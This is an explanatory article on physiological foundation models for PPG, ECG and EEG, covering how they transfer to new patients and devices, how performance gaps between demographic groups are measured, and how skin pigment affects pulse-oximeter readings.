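# Physiological foundation models: transfer to new patients and devices, and accuracy across demographic groups

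## Physiological signals and the models pre-trained on them

Physiological foundation models are neural networks that researchers first train on large collections of body signals, mostly without labels, and then adapt to many medical tasks. Researchers used to build a separate network for each task. To find irregular heartbeats in watch recordings, for example, a team collected recordings, paid specialists to label them, and trained a network that could do nothing else. With pre-training, most of the learning happens at a stage that doesn't need specialists to label the recordings. *Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which was pre-trained on heart signals from about 1.7 million people and then adapted to diagnosis, blood-pressure measurement and the prediction of death within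 a year, among other tasks.

### What the sensors record

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse by shining a small lamp into the skin and detecting the light that passes through or bounces back. Each heartbeat swells the vessels with blood, which absorbs light, so the detector records one wave per beat. The spacing of the waves gives the heart rate and reveals some rhythm disorders. Pulse oximeters also use PPG to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Doctors write SpO2 for this estimate and SaO2 for the value in arterial blood. *pyPPG*, which introduces a software toolbox for analysing the shape of the wave, lists vessel stiffness, blood pressure, breathing and the nervous control of the heart among the influences on it. People therefore hope to read blood pressure or disease risk from a watch. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist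 Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested PPG models on 51 tasks, including predicting cholesterol and blood-test values. But in one set of experiments, no model could predict 30 of the 45 numerical targets.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A hospital ECG has 12 leads, each recording that activity from a different direction, while handheld recorders, watches and adhesive patches usually capture one or two. Doctors read the heart's rhythm and electrical conduction directly from the trace. Models also estimate things doctors normally check by other means, such as the heart's pumping strength, and outcomes nobody can check yet, such as survival. Gu and colleagues' model predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.82 for the best network trained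 from scratch. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Each channel measures the tiny voltage difference between an electrode and a reference point. Clinicians use EEG to score sleep stages and to look for epilepsy and other abnormalities, and models do the same tasks. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the reference or the montage (the scheme for pairing electrodes) alone can alter the signal's size, its pattern over the scalp and its apparent frequencies, even if nothing in the brain changes.

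### From pulse waves to a heart rate

*Pulse-PPG* (Saha, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pre-trained a network with 28.5 million parameters on unlabelled PPG from 120 people who wore a smartwatch for up to 100 days. The data comprised 822,247 four-minute segments. The network learned to place two segments close together when their small recurring shapes matched and further apart when they did not. After this self-supervised pre-training, it turns any segment of PPG into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers.

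An embedding is not yet a heart rate. The cheapest way to get one is a frozen probe: leave the network as it is, and fit a weighted sum to its output,

$$\text{heart rate} = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{512} z_{512},$$

where the $z$ values are the embedding, and recordings with known heart rates fix the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Fine-tuning is the more expensive route. It adds a small predictor on top and then adjusts all 28.5 million parameters as well.

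Saha and colleagues tested both a frozen probe and fine-tuning on PPG-DaLiA, a dataset in which 15 people wore a wrist sensor while they walked, cycled, drove and played table football. Guessing the average heart rate every time gives a mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the error) of 19.3 beats per minute. The frozen probe reduced this to 8.9 and fine-tuning to 3.7. These figures depend on the details of the experiment, and Kataria and colleagues got 5.9 when they fine-tuned the same model on the same dataset under their own protocol.

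The Apple Watch already uses a similar chain for its hypertension notifications. Apple (2025) trained a feature extractor on unlabelled PPG, then fitted linear models to its output using data from participants who measured their blood pressure at home. The watch averages the resulting scores over 30 days and alerts the wearer if the average crosses a threshold. In a validation study of 1,863 people, the watch identified 41.2% of those with hypertension and raised no alert for 92.3% of the rest.

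### Three kinds of transfer test

Whether such a model "generalises" depends on what the testers changed and what they refitted. Three test designs are common, and some are much stronger than others.

The same-source test is the weakest. It uses new patients from the source that supplied the training data, which must at least be split by person so that no one's recordings appear in both the training and test sets. The one-year mortality result above comes from a same-source test, since the test ECGs came from the Brazilian collection that supplied much of the pre-training data.

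A retrained test uses a new dataset but fits the probe, or tunes the whole model, on labelled recordings from it. The Pulse-PPG heart-rate figures come from such tests. They show that the embeddings hold heart-rate information from an unfamiliar wrist sensor, but not whether the finished estimator would work on another sensor. The label "zero-shot" can obscure this reliance on labelled data. Kataria and colleagues ran a version in which no parameters changed and each prediction came from the five most similar labelled examples, but they note that it still needs labels from the new task and so is not truly zero-shot.

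The strongest of the three designs is the unchanged test, which applies the finished predictor to a new dataset without retraining. This is what happens when a hospital buys software or a customer puts on a watch. Some studies fall between the designs. Apple, for example, locked its algorithm and recruited people for a separate study, but the watch stayed the same.

A model that does well on the easier tests may still fail the hardest one, for reasons that differ between the easier tests. In a same-source test, training and test data share equipment and recording habits, and a model can rely on these. Mussabayeva and colleagues created this problem deliberately. They prepared the same EEG recordings with different references and trained a simple classifier on data in which one reference tended to accompany the diagnosis. When they reversed that pairing on the same held-out records, the classifier's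 AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22, while a control classifier trained without the pairing was unaffected. Neither ordinary accuracy tests nor a test of transfer between references had revealed the problem.

A retrained test fits a probe on the new data, which also corrects for the new sensor's effect on the embedding. This is a weakness because a user at home has no labelled recordings to make that correction with. Accuracy within a dataset is also a poor guide to accuracy outside it. On the classification tasks of Kataria and colleagues, the model family with the best average score (74.0%) came third of four on unseen datasets (57.5%).

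ECG models can perform poorly when tested unchanged on a new device. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested seven published models that had average AUROCs between 86% and 90% on 12-lead hospital recordings. The models scored between 41% and 81% on real recordings from a handheld device, and between 48% and 70% on those from a patch. The tasks differed, so the gap between these scores and the hospital ones doesn't measure the loss in accuracy, but several of the models performed close to chance.

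Results for blood pressure are less consistent. In *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (2025), Moulaeifard and colleagues trained five ordinary networks on PPG. The best had an average systolic error of 13.9 mmHg on data from its own source and 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg on external datasets, so it was sometimes more accurate on external data. The review *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) notes that the errors followed the difference in blood pressures between training and test data. A low error can therefore mean that the test population was easy to predict. The review also reports an experiment by Weber-Boisvert and colleagues in which models trained on the hospital dataset MIMIC lost nearly all predictive power on another dataset, PPG-BP, and models trained on PPG-BP did just as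 badly on MIMIC.

Even an unchanged test covers only one place, one period and one kind of patient, so *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues against calling a model "validated" on the basis of one. Poor results also need careful interpretation. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares a model's accuracy at a new hospital for patients who resemble the development population and for those who do not. A drop only among the dissimilar patients suggests a different patient mix, while a drop among the similar ones suggests that the model was less reliable than it had seemed.

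### What changes between one setting and another

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Some of this shift comes from differences between patients. Illness changes heart rhythm, blood flow and blood vessels, and arteries stiffen with age, which alters the pulse wave even in healthy people. A model trained mostly on intensive-care patients has learned from people whose physiology is unusual.

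The signal also depends on the sensor and its position. A fingertip clip measures light that has passed through the finger. A watch has its light source and detector on the same side and measures reflected light. *Signal Quality of Reflective-Mode Photoplethysmograms Across Anatomical Sites* explains that reflection works almost anywhere on the body but is more affected by poor contact and weak local blood flow. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Diagnostics Using Photoplethysmography (PPG)* adds that pressure from the device can partly close an artery and distort the wave, and that posture affects the signal because raising or lowering the arm changes the blood pressure in it. Skin pigment also affects the signal.

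Movement is the main difference between recordings made in the clinic and in daily life. Saha and colleagues show that pulse-wave quality is slightly lower in a supervised laboratory than in hospital, and much lower in daily life, where straps are loose and the light changes. What people are doing matters even when they lie still. Pulse-PPG clearly failed at only one task, recognising disturbed sleep, where a probe on the frozen model scored an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing. Saha and colleagues attribute this to participants wearing the watch only while awake. That is plausible, but the sleep recordings came from children wearing an oximeter attached to a phone, so the sensor and very likely the age range also differed.

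Hospital practice can also affect how well a model transfers. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) used charted measurements rather than raw waveforms to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Summaries of how a patient's measurements had changed over time predicted death better than the latest values alone, both in later patients at the training hospital and in 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, where AUROC rose from 0.790 to 0.819. Pike then added features for when and how often staff had taken the measurements. These helped at the training hospital (0.870 to 0.876) but gave no clear benefit at the others (0.819 to 0.818). How often a nurse takes a reading depends partly on how worried the staff are and partly on local routine, which differs between hospitals. When Pike trained on the many-hospital data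 instead, the benefit of the timing features did carry over.

A demographic group can differ from the rest of the population on several of these at once. In Apple's validation study, the Asian participants were younger than the others (43.0 years on average against 50.9) and had a lower body mass index (27.7 against 30.9). The feature catches less hypertension in younger or leaner people of any background. After adjusting for these and other differences, Apple found that the feature performed about as well for Asian participants as for everyone else. The adjustment helps explain a gap between groups, but a young, lean user with high blood pressure is still less likely to get an alert than an older or heavier one. Recording conditions can also differ between groups. If one hospital serves mostly one community and uses one brand of sensor, a difference caused by the sensor can look like a difference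 between groups.

### Skin tone, race, ethnicity, sex and gender

Skin tone is a physical property, which a colour meter can measure or an observer can match to a chart. Race is a social category that a patient reports or a clerk assigns, from a list that varies by country. Ethnicity concerns shared ancestry or culture, though American health data often record only whether a patient is Hispanic, as a separate question from race. Sex refers to biological characteristics and is usually recorded as female or male, whereas gender refers to identity and social role. Dataset labels do not reliably distinguish sex from gender. For example, Gu and colleagues report predicting "gender" from the heart signals of surgical patients, but the column almost certainly holds registered sex.

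Researchers often use race as a stand-in for skin tone, largely because hospital records usually list race but rarely include a measurement of skin tone. Much of the research on oximeter errors has had to rely on this substitution, which is rough. In Apple's validation group, for which the company recorded both, 17.2% of participants were Black or African American, but only 12.2% of the whole group had Fitzpatrick type V or VI, the two darkest of six skin types. Even if everyone with type V or VI was Black, nearly three in ten of the Black participants had a lighter type. Ethnicity is no better a guide. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* covers three of the six types within one ethnic group. Using race in place of skin tone can make a real effect of pigment harder to detect, because it mixes light and dark skin in one category. It can also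 suggest an effect where none exists, if the groups differ in illness, age or hospital.

Studies of physiological foundation models have to test separately whether accuracy carries over to new settings and whether it is equal across groups of people. At a new hospital, a model could lose accuracy equally for everyone, or keep its average accuracy while missing more disease in a small group of patients.

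## How a performance gap between groups is measured

A performance gap is the difference in an accuracy measure between two groups, or between the best-served and worst-served groups. Its apparent size depends on the measure. A device can show no gap by one common measure and a threefold gap by another. The reason is easiest to see with the pulse oximeter, because its main output is a single number.

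### Errors in a reading

When staff take an arterial blood sample and an oximeter reading together, the error is $e_i = \text{SpO2}_i - \text{SaO2}_i$. Over the $n$ pairs from one group,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum e_i, \qquad \text{precision} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (e_i - \text{bias})^2},$$

$$\text{ARMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{precision}^2}.$$

Bias is the systematic part of the error. Precision is the scatter around the bias, so a smaller number is better. Accuracy root mean square (ARMS) combines the two and is the usual accuracy figure for oximeters. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), defines ARMS over the pooled repeated measurements of all participants. Studies of heart rate and blood pressure more often report the mean absolute error, $\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_i|$, and the MAE gap between groups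 A and B is $|\text{MAE}_A - \text{MAE}_B|$.

Both ARMS and MAE discard the sign of the error, which matters most for an alarm. Suppose everyone's true SaO2 is 90%, the alarm sounds at readings of 92% or less, and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The oximeter reads 0.75 points too low on average in group A and 0.75 points too high in group B, so ARMS is $\sqrt{0.75^2 + 2^2} = 2.14$ in both groups. But the mean reading in group A is 89.25%, which is 1.375 standard deviations below the alarm threshold, and the alarm misses about 8% of cases. In group B the mean is 90.75%, only 0.625 standard deviations below the threshold, and the alarm misses about 27%.

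For people with a safer true saturation of 94%, the same calculation gives the mirror image, with more false alarms in group A.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (points) | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Precision (points) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| ARMS (points) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| MAE (points) | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Missed cases at a true SaO2 of 90% | 8% | 27% |
| False alarms at a true SaO2 of 94% | 27% | 8% |
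| AUROC for telling 90% from 94% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The same happens with real devices. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent pattern in ARMS across skin tones, even where missed cases rose steeply. The FDA's draft therefore adds a direct test of the gap in bias. Medical Brief reports that the difference in bias between light and dark skin would have to stay under 1.5 points at saturations of 85% to 100%, and under 3.5 points between 70% and 85%. The gap in the example above equals the first limit. A device with biases of −0.7 and +0.7 would meet that limit but still miss 9% of cases in one group and 26% in the other. The draft is not yet in effect. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists its completion among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027.

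### Missed cases and false alarms

Once a reading or a risk score triggers a yes-or-no decision, there are two ways to be wrong. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the test misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the test flags:

$$\text{FNR} = \frac{\text{missed cases}}{\text{all with the condition}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all without the condition}}.$$

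Sensitivity is 1 − the false negative rate, and specificity is 1 − the false positive rate. Some audits combine the gaps in these measures into one number, the equalized-odds difference. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) define it in *KAISEN*, a study of how fairness audits fail, as the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate. This number makes it easy to rank groups but hides whether the gap comes from missed cases or false alarms. For a sepsis alarm, Roy and colleagues would give priority to missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because delay in treating sepsis leads to deaths.

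The rate of missed hypoxaemia also depends on the denominator. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people in group B have a saturation of 90% and the rest 94%. The oximeter misses about 13 of the 50, a false negative rate of 27%. About 880 people in the group get a reassuring reading, and the 13 make up only 1.5% of them. Either figure could be reported as "missed hypoxaemia", so a reader can't compare two devices by setting one study's 27% against another's 1.5%.

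### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks people, not on an alarm threshold. The AUROC gap is $|\text{AUROC}_A - \text{AUROC}_B|$, with each group ranked separately. In the oximeter example the gap is zero, because adding the same amount to every reading in a group leaves the order within the group unchanged. The AUROC gap therefore does not detect a constant shift between groups, even when the shift causes the alarm to miss many cases.

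*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) recommends also comparing rankings across groups, by measuring how often a sick person from one group ranks above a healthy person from another. In the example, a person with low oxygen in group A gets a lower reading than a healthy person in group B 97% of the time, but a person with low oxygen in group B gets a lower reading than a healthy person in group A only 81% of the time. If a hospital gives its one spare bed to whoever has the lowest reading, sick patients in group B will be passed over for healthy patients in the other group more often than sick patients in group A will.

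When the outcome is the time until an event, such as a diagnosis of heart failure, the C-index replaces AUROC. It is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the person with the higher predicted risk had the event first. A pair is not comparable if it is unknown who had the event first, for example because one person left the study early.

Calibration concerns what a score means. A model that gives risks as probabilities is calibrated within group $g$ if, among members of that group with a score of $s$, a fraction $s$ really have the condition:

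$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = g) = s.$$

Analysts sort the scores into bins, take the difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by the number of people in it. Roy and colleagues also report the bin with the largest error, since an average can hide it, and they repeat the calculation with different bins because the result can depend on how the scores are divided.

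An oximeter doesn't output a probability, but the same reading can still indicate a different chance of low oxygen in different groups. If half of each group has a true saturation of 90% and half 94%, a patient with a reading of 92% has a 32% chance of low oxygen in group A and a 68% chance in group B. A nurse who treats these two patients alike makes a mistake with at least one of them.

### More than two groups

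With several groups, the simplest summary is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, for example $\max_g C_g - \min_g C_g$, where $C_g$ is the C-index for group $g$. The coefficient of variation uses all the groups' scores, dividing their standard deviation by their mean. Worst-group accuracy is the score of the worst-served group alone.

Suppose a model has a C-index of 0.80 in four groups and 0.70 in a fifth. The largest difference is 0.10, worst-group accuracy is 0.70, and the coefficient of variation is about 5% (a standard deviation of 0.04 divided by a mean of 0.78). The coefficient of variation is small mainly because the model does well in four of the five groups. Adding five more groups at 0.80 would lower it to about 4%, even though the model would perform no better in the group at 0.70.

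### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

When groups have different rates of disease, a model generally cannot be calibrated in every group and also have the same error rates in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for three requirements: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the disease, and the same average score in both groups for people without it.

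The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let $x$ be the average score of people with the condition and $y$ the average score of people without it, the same in both groups. In a group with disease rate $p$, the average score over everyone is $px + (1-p)y$. Calibration forces that average to equal $p$, so

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1 - x).$$

Two groups with different values of $p$ can satisfy this with the same $x$ and $y$ only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if prediction is almost perfect or the groups' disease rates are almost equal.

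Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions while studying a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It rests on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the condition:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR}).$$

A test can catch 80% of cases and have a PPV of 60% in two groups, yet have different false positive rates if the disease is more common in one of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with disease rates of 10% and 30%. In the first group, the test catches 80 people and raises 53 false alarms among 900 healthy people, a false positive rate of 6%. In the second, it catches 240 and raises 160 false alarms among 700 healthy people, a rate of 23%. If engineers instead hold the false positive rate at 10% in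 both groups and the test still catches 80% of cases, the PPV becomes 47% in the first and 77% in the second. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept, and the choice depends on how the score will be used. Calibration matters most if doctors read the score as a probability, while missed cases matter more if the score triggers an automatic alarm that nobody double-checks.

These theorems show that some gap must remain when disease rates differ between groups, but not that a particular gap was unavoidable, so they do not justify dismissing gaps in general, as people sometimes use them to do. In the oximeter example, calibration and error rates are both unequal even though the disease rates are the same, and removing the bias would fix both.

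### The mix of patients

Rank measures have a further weakness, which is that they depend on how varied the people in a group are. It is easier to rank a group that contains both 30-year-olds and 90-year-olds by their risk of dying than a group of people who are all about 70. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the relation for one normally distributed predictor with the same spread in people with and without the condition:

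$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\beta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the predictor's standard deviation and $\beta$ is its effect on the log-odds of the condition. If each year of age adds 0.1 to the log-odds, a group whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years gets an AUROC of 0.76. A group with a standard deviation of 5 years gets 0.64, from the same model and with age having exactly the same effect.

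Real data show the same pattern. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes work by Pennells and colleagues on a coronary heart disease model, whose C-index was about 0.05 higher for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. An AUROC gap of 0.05 between two ethnic groups could therefore come entirely from a difference in how widely their ages vary. Such differences can also hide a real problem. In simulations in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, the predictors worked less well in the second of two populations, but its patients were also more varied, so a test based on the change in AUROC detected no difference.

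Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor, with unlimited and representative data, will usually perform differently in groups whose health differs. They suggest reweighting the whole population to resemble the group in a chosen respect, such as age or the distribution of risk scores, then comparing the group's accuracy with that of the reweighted population. If the difference disappears, the chosen factor accounts for it.

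Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this method. A model that learned almost nothing about older patients, because there were few in its training data, will do badly for older people of every group. Reweighting by age then explains the gap for a group with many older members without closing it, as with Apple's hypertension feature. Better training data would have narrowed the gap.

The overall AUROC for a mixed population is even harder to interpret, because it includes pairs of people from different groups. In the oximeter example, pairs from the same group give 0.92, while pairs from different groups give 0.81 if the patient with low oxygen is in group B and 0.97 if that patient is in group A. The overall figure therefore approaches 0.81 when nearly all the patients with low oxygen are in group B and nearly all the healthy ones are in group A, and it approaches 0.97 when the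 groups are swapped. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) uses these cross-group pairs to work out when one model will keep a higher AUROC than another as the mix changes. Its guarantees assume that nothing changes within each group, an assumption that may well fail at a new hospital.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because accuracy falls in the better-served group. If a software update added 1.5 points to every reading in group A, the oximeter would miss 27% of cases in both groups and the gap would be zero, with no benefit to anyone in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down.

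Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers first reclassify some borderline Black patients from low to high risk. This catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms, and they continue until the false alarms become unacceptable. They can close the remaining gap only by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, which makes the system miss more cancers among white patients too.

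Common methods for narrowing a performance gap automatically lower performance for the better-served group. They look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality constraint between groups. The way to satisfy that constraint with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain decisions in both groups, from negative to positive in one and from positive to negative in the other. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, the gap narrowed partly because performance fell for the better-served group. They also point out that standard reports give only the difference between groups, so a reader can't see that fall.

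They propose instead setting a minimum for every group, such as requiring the system to catch at least 85% of cases in each. Worst-group accuracy similarly focuses on the group with the poorest results. In the oximeter example, it stays at 73% after the harmful update, correctly showing no improvement, but it does not reflect the harm to group A. It is safest to report every group's figure alongside the gap.

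### Count people, not windows

All these measures are estimates from a sample, and samples of minority groups are often tiny. Recordings from wearables can disguise this. PPG-DaLiA, the heart-rate dataset with 15 wearers, yields thousands of short windows of signal, but windows from one wrist share the same skin, strap and heart. If the average error differs between people with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and between one person's windows with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, then $n$ people with $m$ windows each give a standard error of

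$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}.$$

Adding more windows per person shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma_b = 3$ and $\sigma_w = 6$ beats per minute, 15 people and 1,000 windows each, the standard error is 0.78 beats per minute. An analyst who treated the 15,000 windows as independent would get 0.05 and overstate the precision. If only five of the 15 wearers have dark skin, the 95% confidence interval for their average error extends about 3.7 beats per minute either way, which is more than most gaps researchers would hope to detect. Oximeter studies can have the same problem. Martin and colleagues mention a pilot study with 350 pairs of measurements from only 12 patients, five of them with dark skin.

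The Wilson interval works reasonably well for rates in small samples, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it for sensitivity and specificity. If a model detects a rhythm disorder in 12 of the 15 people who have it in a small group, and in 270 of 300 in a large group, its sensitivities are 80% and 90%. The 95% intervals are 55% to 93% for the small group and 86% to 93% for the large one. Newcombe's method combines these into an interval for the gap, which runs from 35 points in the large group's favour to 4 points in the small group's, so the data are consistent with both a serious failure and no gap.

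The 15 in this calculation are people with the disorder. As Roy and colleagues stress, a gap in missed cases depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, so 300 volunteers with a 5% disease rate provide only 15 useful ones. They also warn that a clean audit may mean that no disparity exists, that the test looked in the wrong place, or that the group was too small, and the printed result looks the same each time. (Their own experiments used synthetic data.)

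Small samples can create apparent gaps as well as hide real ones. The difference between the best and worst groups can't be negative, so noise inflates it on average. If a model is equally good in five groups and each group's C-index has a standard error of 0.03, the best and worst groups will still differ by 0.07 on average. Testing many groups separately also produces false findings. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for each comparison stricter as the number of comparisons grows. This reduces false findings but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. Recruiting more people is a better solution. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters raises the recommended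 minimum from 10 participants to 150, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups.

### How studies record skin tone

A study that puts people in the wrong skin-tone group will underestimate the gap. If groups A and B in the oximeter example were equal numbers of people with light and dark skin, and an observer put a fifth of each in the wrong group, the measured rates of missed cases would be 12% and 23% instead of 8% and 27%. Three methods of classifying skin tone are common, and all have weaknesses.

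The six Fitzpatrick types classify skin by how readily it burns and tans in the sun. The scale is familiar to doctors and free to use. But it was designed around tanning, it relies on self-report or an observer's impression, and it groups the whole range of dark skin into its last types.

The Monk scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk with Google, has ten shades that an observer compares with the skin. It covers dark skin more finely, but the observer still judges by eye. Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025) note in *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* that such scales can miss undertones. The shades on printed charts also vary from printer to printer.

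The individual typology angle (ITA) comes from a colour meter, which measures lightness $L^*$ from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and $b^*$, the balance between blue and yellow:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}.$$

For $L^* = 42$ and $b^* = 15$, the ITA is $\arctan(-8/15) \times 180/\pi = -28°$. Lower values mean darker skin. Because the ITA is continuous, analysts can model error against skin tone without dividing people into groups. Those who do use groups disagree on the boundaries. An ITA of −28° is "brown" in the bands of Martin and colleagues but "dark" in those of Burrow and colleagues. The ITA also discards information, since skin with $L^* = 46$ and $b^* = 7.5$ has the same ITA as the first example but is lighter and less yellow.

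Researchers haven't settled where on the body to measure skin tone, and the choice makes a large difference. One of Burrow and colleagues' four volunteers had an ITA of −53° on the back of the index finger and +14° on the palm side, which fall in their "very dark" and "fair" bands. An oximeter clip shines light through both sides. The FDA's draft, according to Medical Brief, would have testers judge the Monk shade at the forehead and measure the ITA where the sensor sits. Professional meters cost $5,000 to $20,000, which helps explain why hospitals rarely own one. Burrow and colleagues got similar values from a phone camera with the flash off and the room dark, but changing only the exposure setting could turn a negative angle into a positive one.

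*Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* (Hao, Matos and colleagues, 2026) reports Fitzpatrick type, Monk shade and meter readings at 16 places on the bodies of 128 hospital patients, so that researchers can compare the methods on the same people. Although 43% of the patients were Black, few had the darkest skin tones, for which oximeter errors cause most concern.

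## How skin pigment changes an optical reading

Light from an oximeter or a watch has to cross the skin to reach the blood, and pigment absorbs part of it. Melanin, the main skin pigment, lies in the epidermis, an outer layer roughly a tenth of a millimetre thick that contains no blood vessels. Melanin absorbs the same share of light throughout each heartbeat, while the share absorbed by the blood beneath varies. Oximeters use this difference to remove the effect of pigment from the reading, but some of the effect seems to remain, and researchers disagree about why.

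### From light to an oxygen reading

A fingertip oximeter shines red and infrared light into the finger. The light crosses the epidermis, scatters through the tissue and blood vessels, and crosses the epidermis again on the far side before reaching a detector. Most of the signal is steady (the DC part), with a small dip at each heartbeat (the AC part).

The oximeter needs two colours because haemoglobin changes colour when it gives up its oxygen. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs about ten times as much red light (660 nanometres) as haemoglobin with oxygen, but a little over half as much infrared light (940 nanometres). So as oxygen falls, the red pulse grows and the infrared pulse shrinks slightly.

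By the Beer–Lambert law, light fades exponentially with the absorption of the material and the distance travelled through it. If a heartbeat lengthens the light's path through arterial blood by $\Delta\ell$, and the blood's absorption at that wavelength is $\mu$, then

$$\frac{\text{AC}}{\text{DC}} = 1 - e^{-\mu\,\Delta\ell} \approx \mu\,\Delta\ell.$$

Dividing by DC removes the brightness of the lamp. Dividing the red result by the infrared one also removes $\Delta\ell$, if both colours follow the same path:

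$$R = \frac{(\text{AC}/\text{DC})_{\text{red}}}{(\text{AC}/\text{DC})_{\text{infrared}}} \approx \frac{\mu_{\text{red}}}{\mu_{\text{infrared}}}.$$

In real tissue the two colours scatter differently and take paths of different lengths, so manufacturers don't calculate saturation from theory. They lower volunteers' oxygen in stages, compare $R$ with arterial blood samples and fit a curve. The textbook version is

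$$\text{SpO2} = 110 - 25R.$$

In *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*, Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues (2024) fed oximeters an artificial signal with a red pulse of 13 millivolts and an infrared pulse of 20 millivolts, each on a steady level of 2,000 millivolts. These values give $R = 0.65$, which the textbook formula converts to a reading of 93.75%. The commercial devices displayed 96 to 98% because each manufacturer uses its own unpublished calibration curve.

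Because the slope is −25, an error of −0.04 in $R$ changes the reading by $-25 \times (-0.04) = +1$ point. In this example, that happens if the red pulse shrinks from 13 to 12.2 millivolts and nothing else changes. This 0.8-millivolt drop is only 0.04% of the detected red light.

### Why melanin should cancel

Suppose melanin lets through a fraction $\alpha$ of the red light and a fraction $\beta$ of the infrared. It dims the steady and pulsing parts of each colour equally, so

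$$R = \frac{\alpha\,\text{AC}_{\text{red}} / \alpha\,\text{DC}_{\text{red}}}{\beta\,\text{AC}_{\text{infrared}} / \beta\,\text{DC}_{\text{infrared}}},$$

and both fractions cancel. Melanin does absorb more red than infrared, but by this argument that alone can't bias the reading.

Narayana Swamy and colleagues checked the algebra by placing filters of synthetic melanin in front of the detectors of six kinds of oximeter. None of the devices read too high, and two gave no reading with the darkest filter. However, the test equipment simulated a pulse by varying the brightness of a lamp and used no blood, so it could not have revealed an error that depends on how melanin changes the light reaching haemoglobin.

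### Where the cancellation can fail

The best-supported explanation is that the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, roughly 20 to 50 nanometres wide, instead of a single wavelength. Rea and Bierman (2023) were early proponents of this explanation, in *Light source spectra are the likely cause of systematic bias*. Melanin removes more of the shorter wavelengths, so the light that reaches the blood is shifted towards longer ones. In the red region, the absorption of haemoglobin without oxygen falls steeply as wavelength increases, so the shifted light produces a smaller pulse. The infrared measurement should hardly change, because haemoglobin's absorption is fairly flat there. As a result, $R$ falls and the reading rises. The error should grow as oxygen falls, because the blood then contains more haemoglobin without oxygen.

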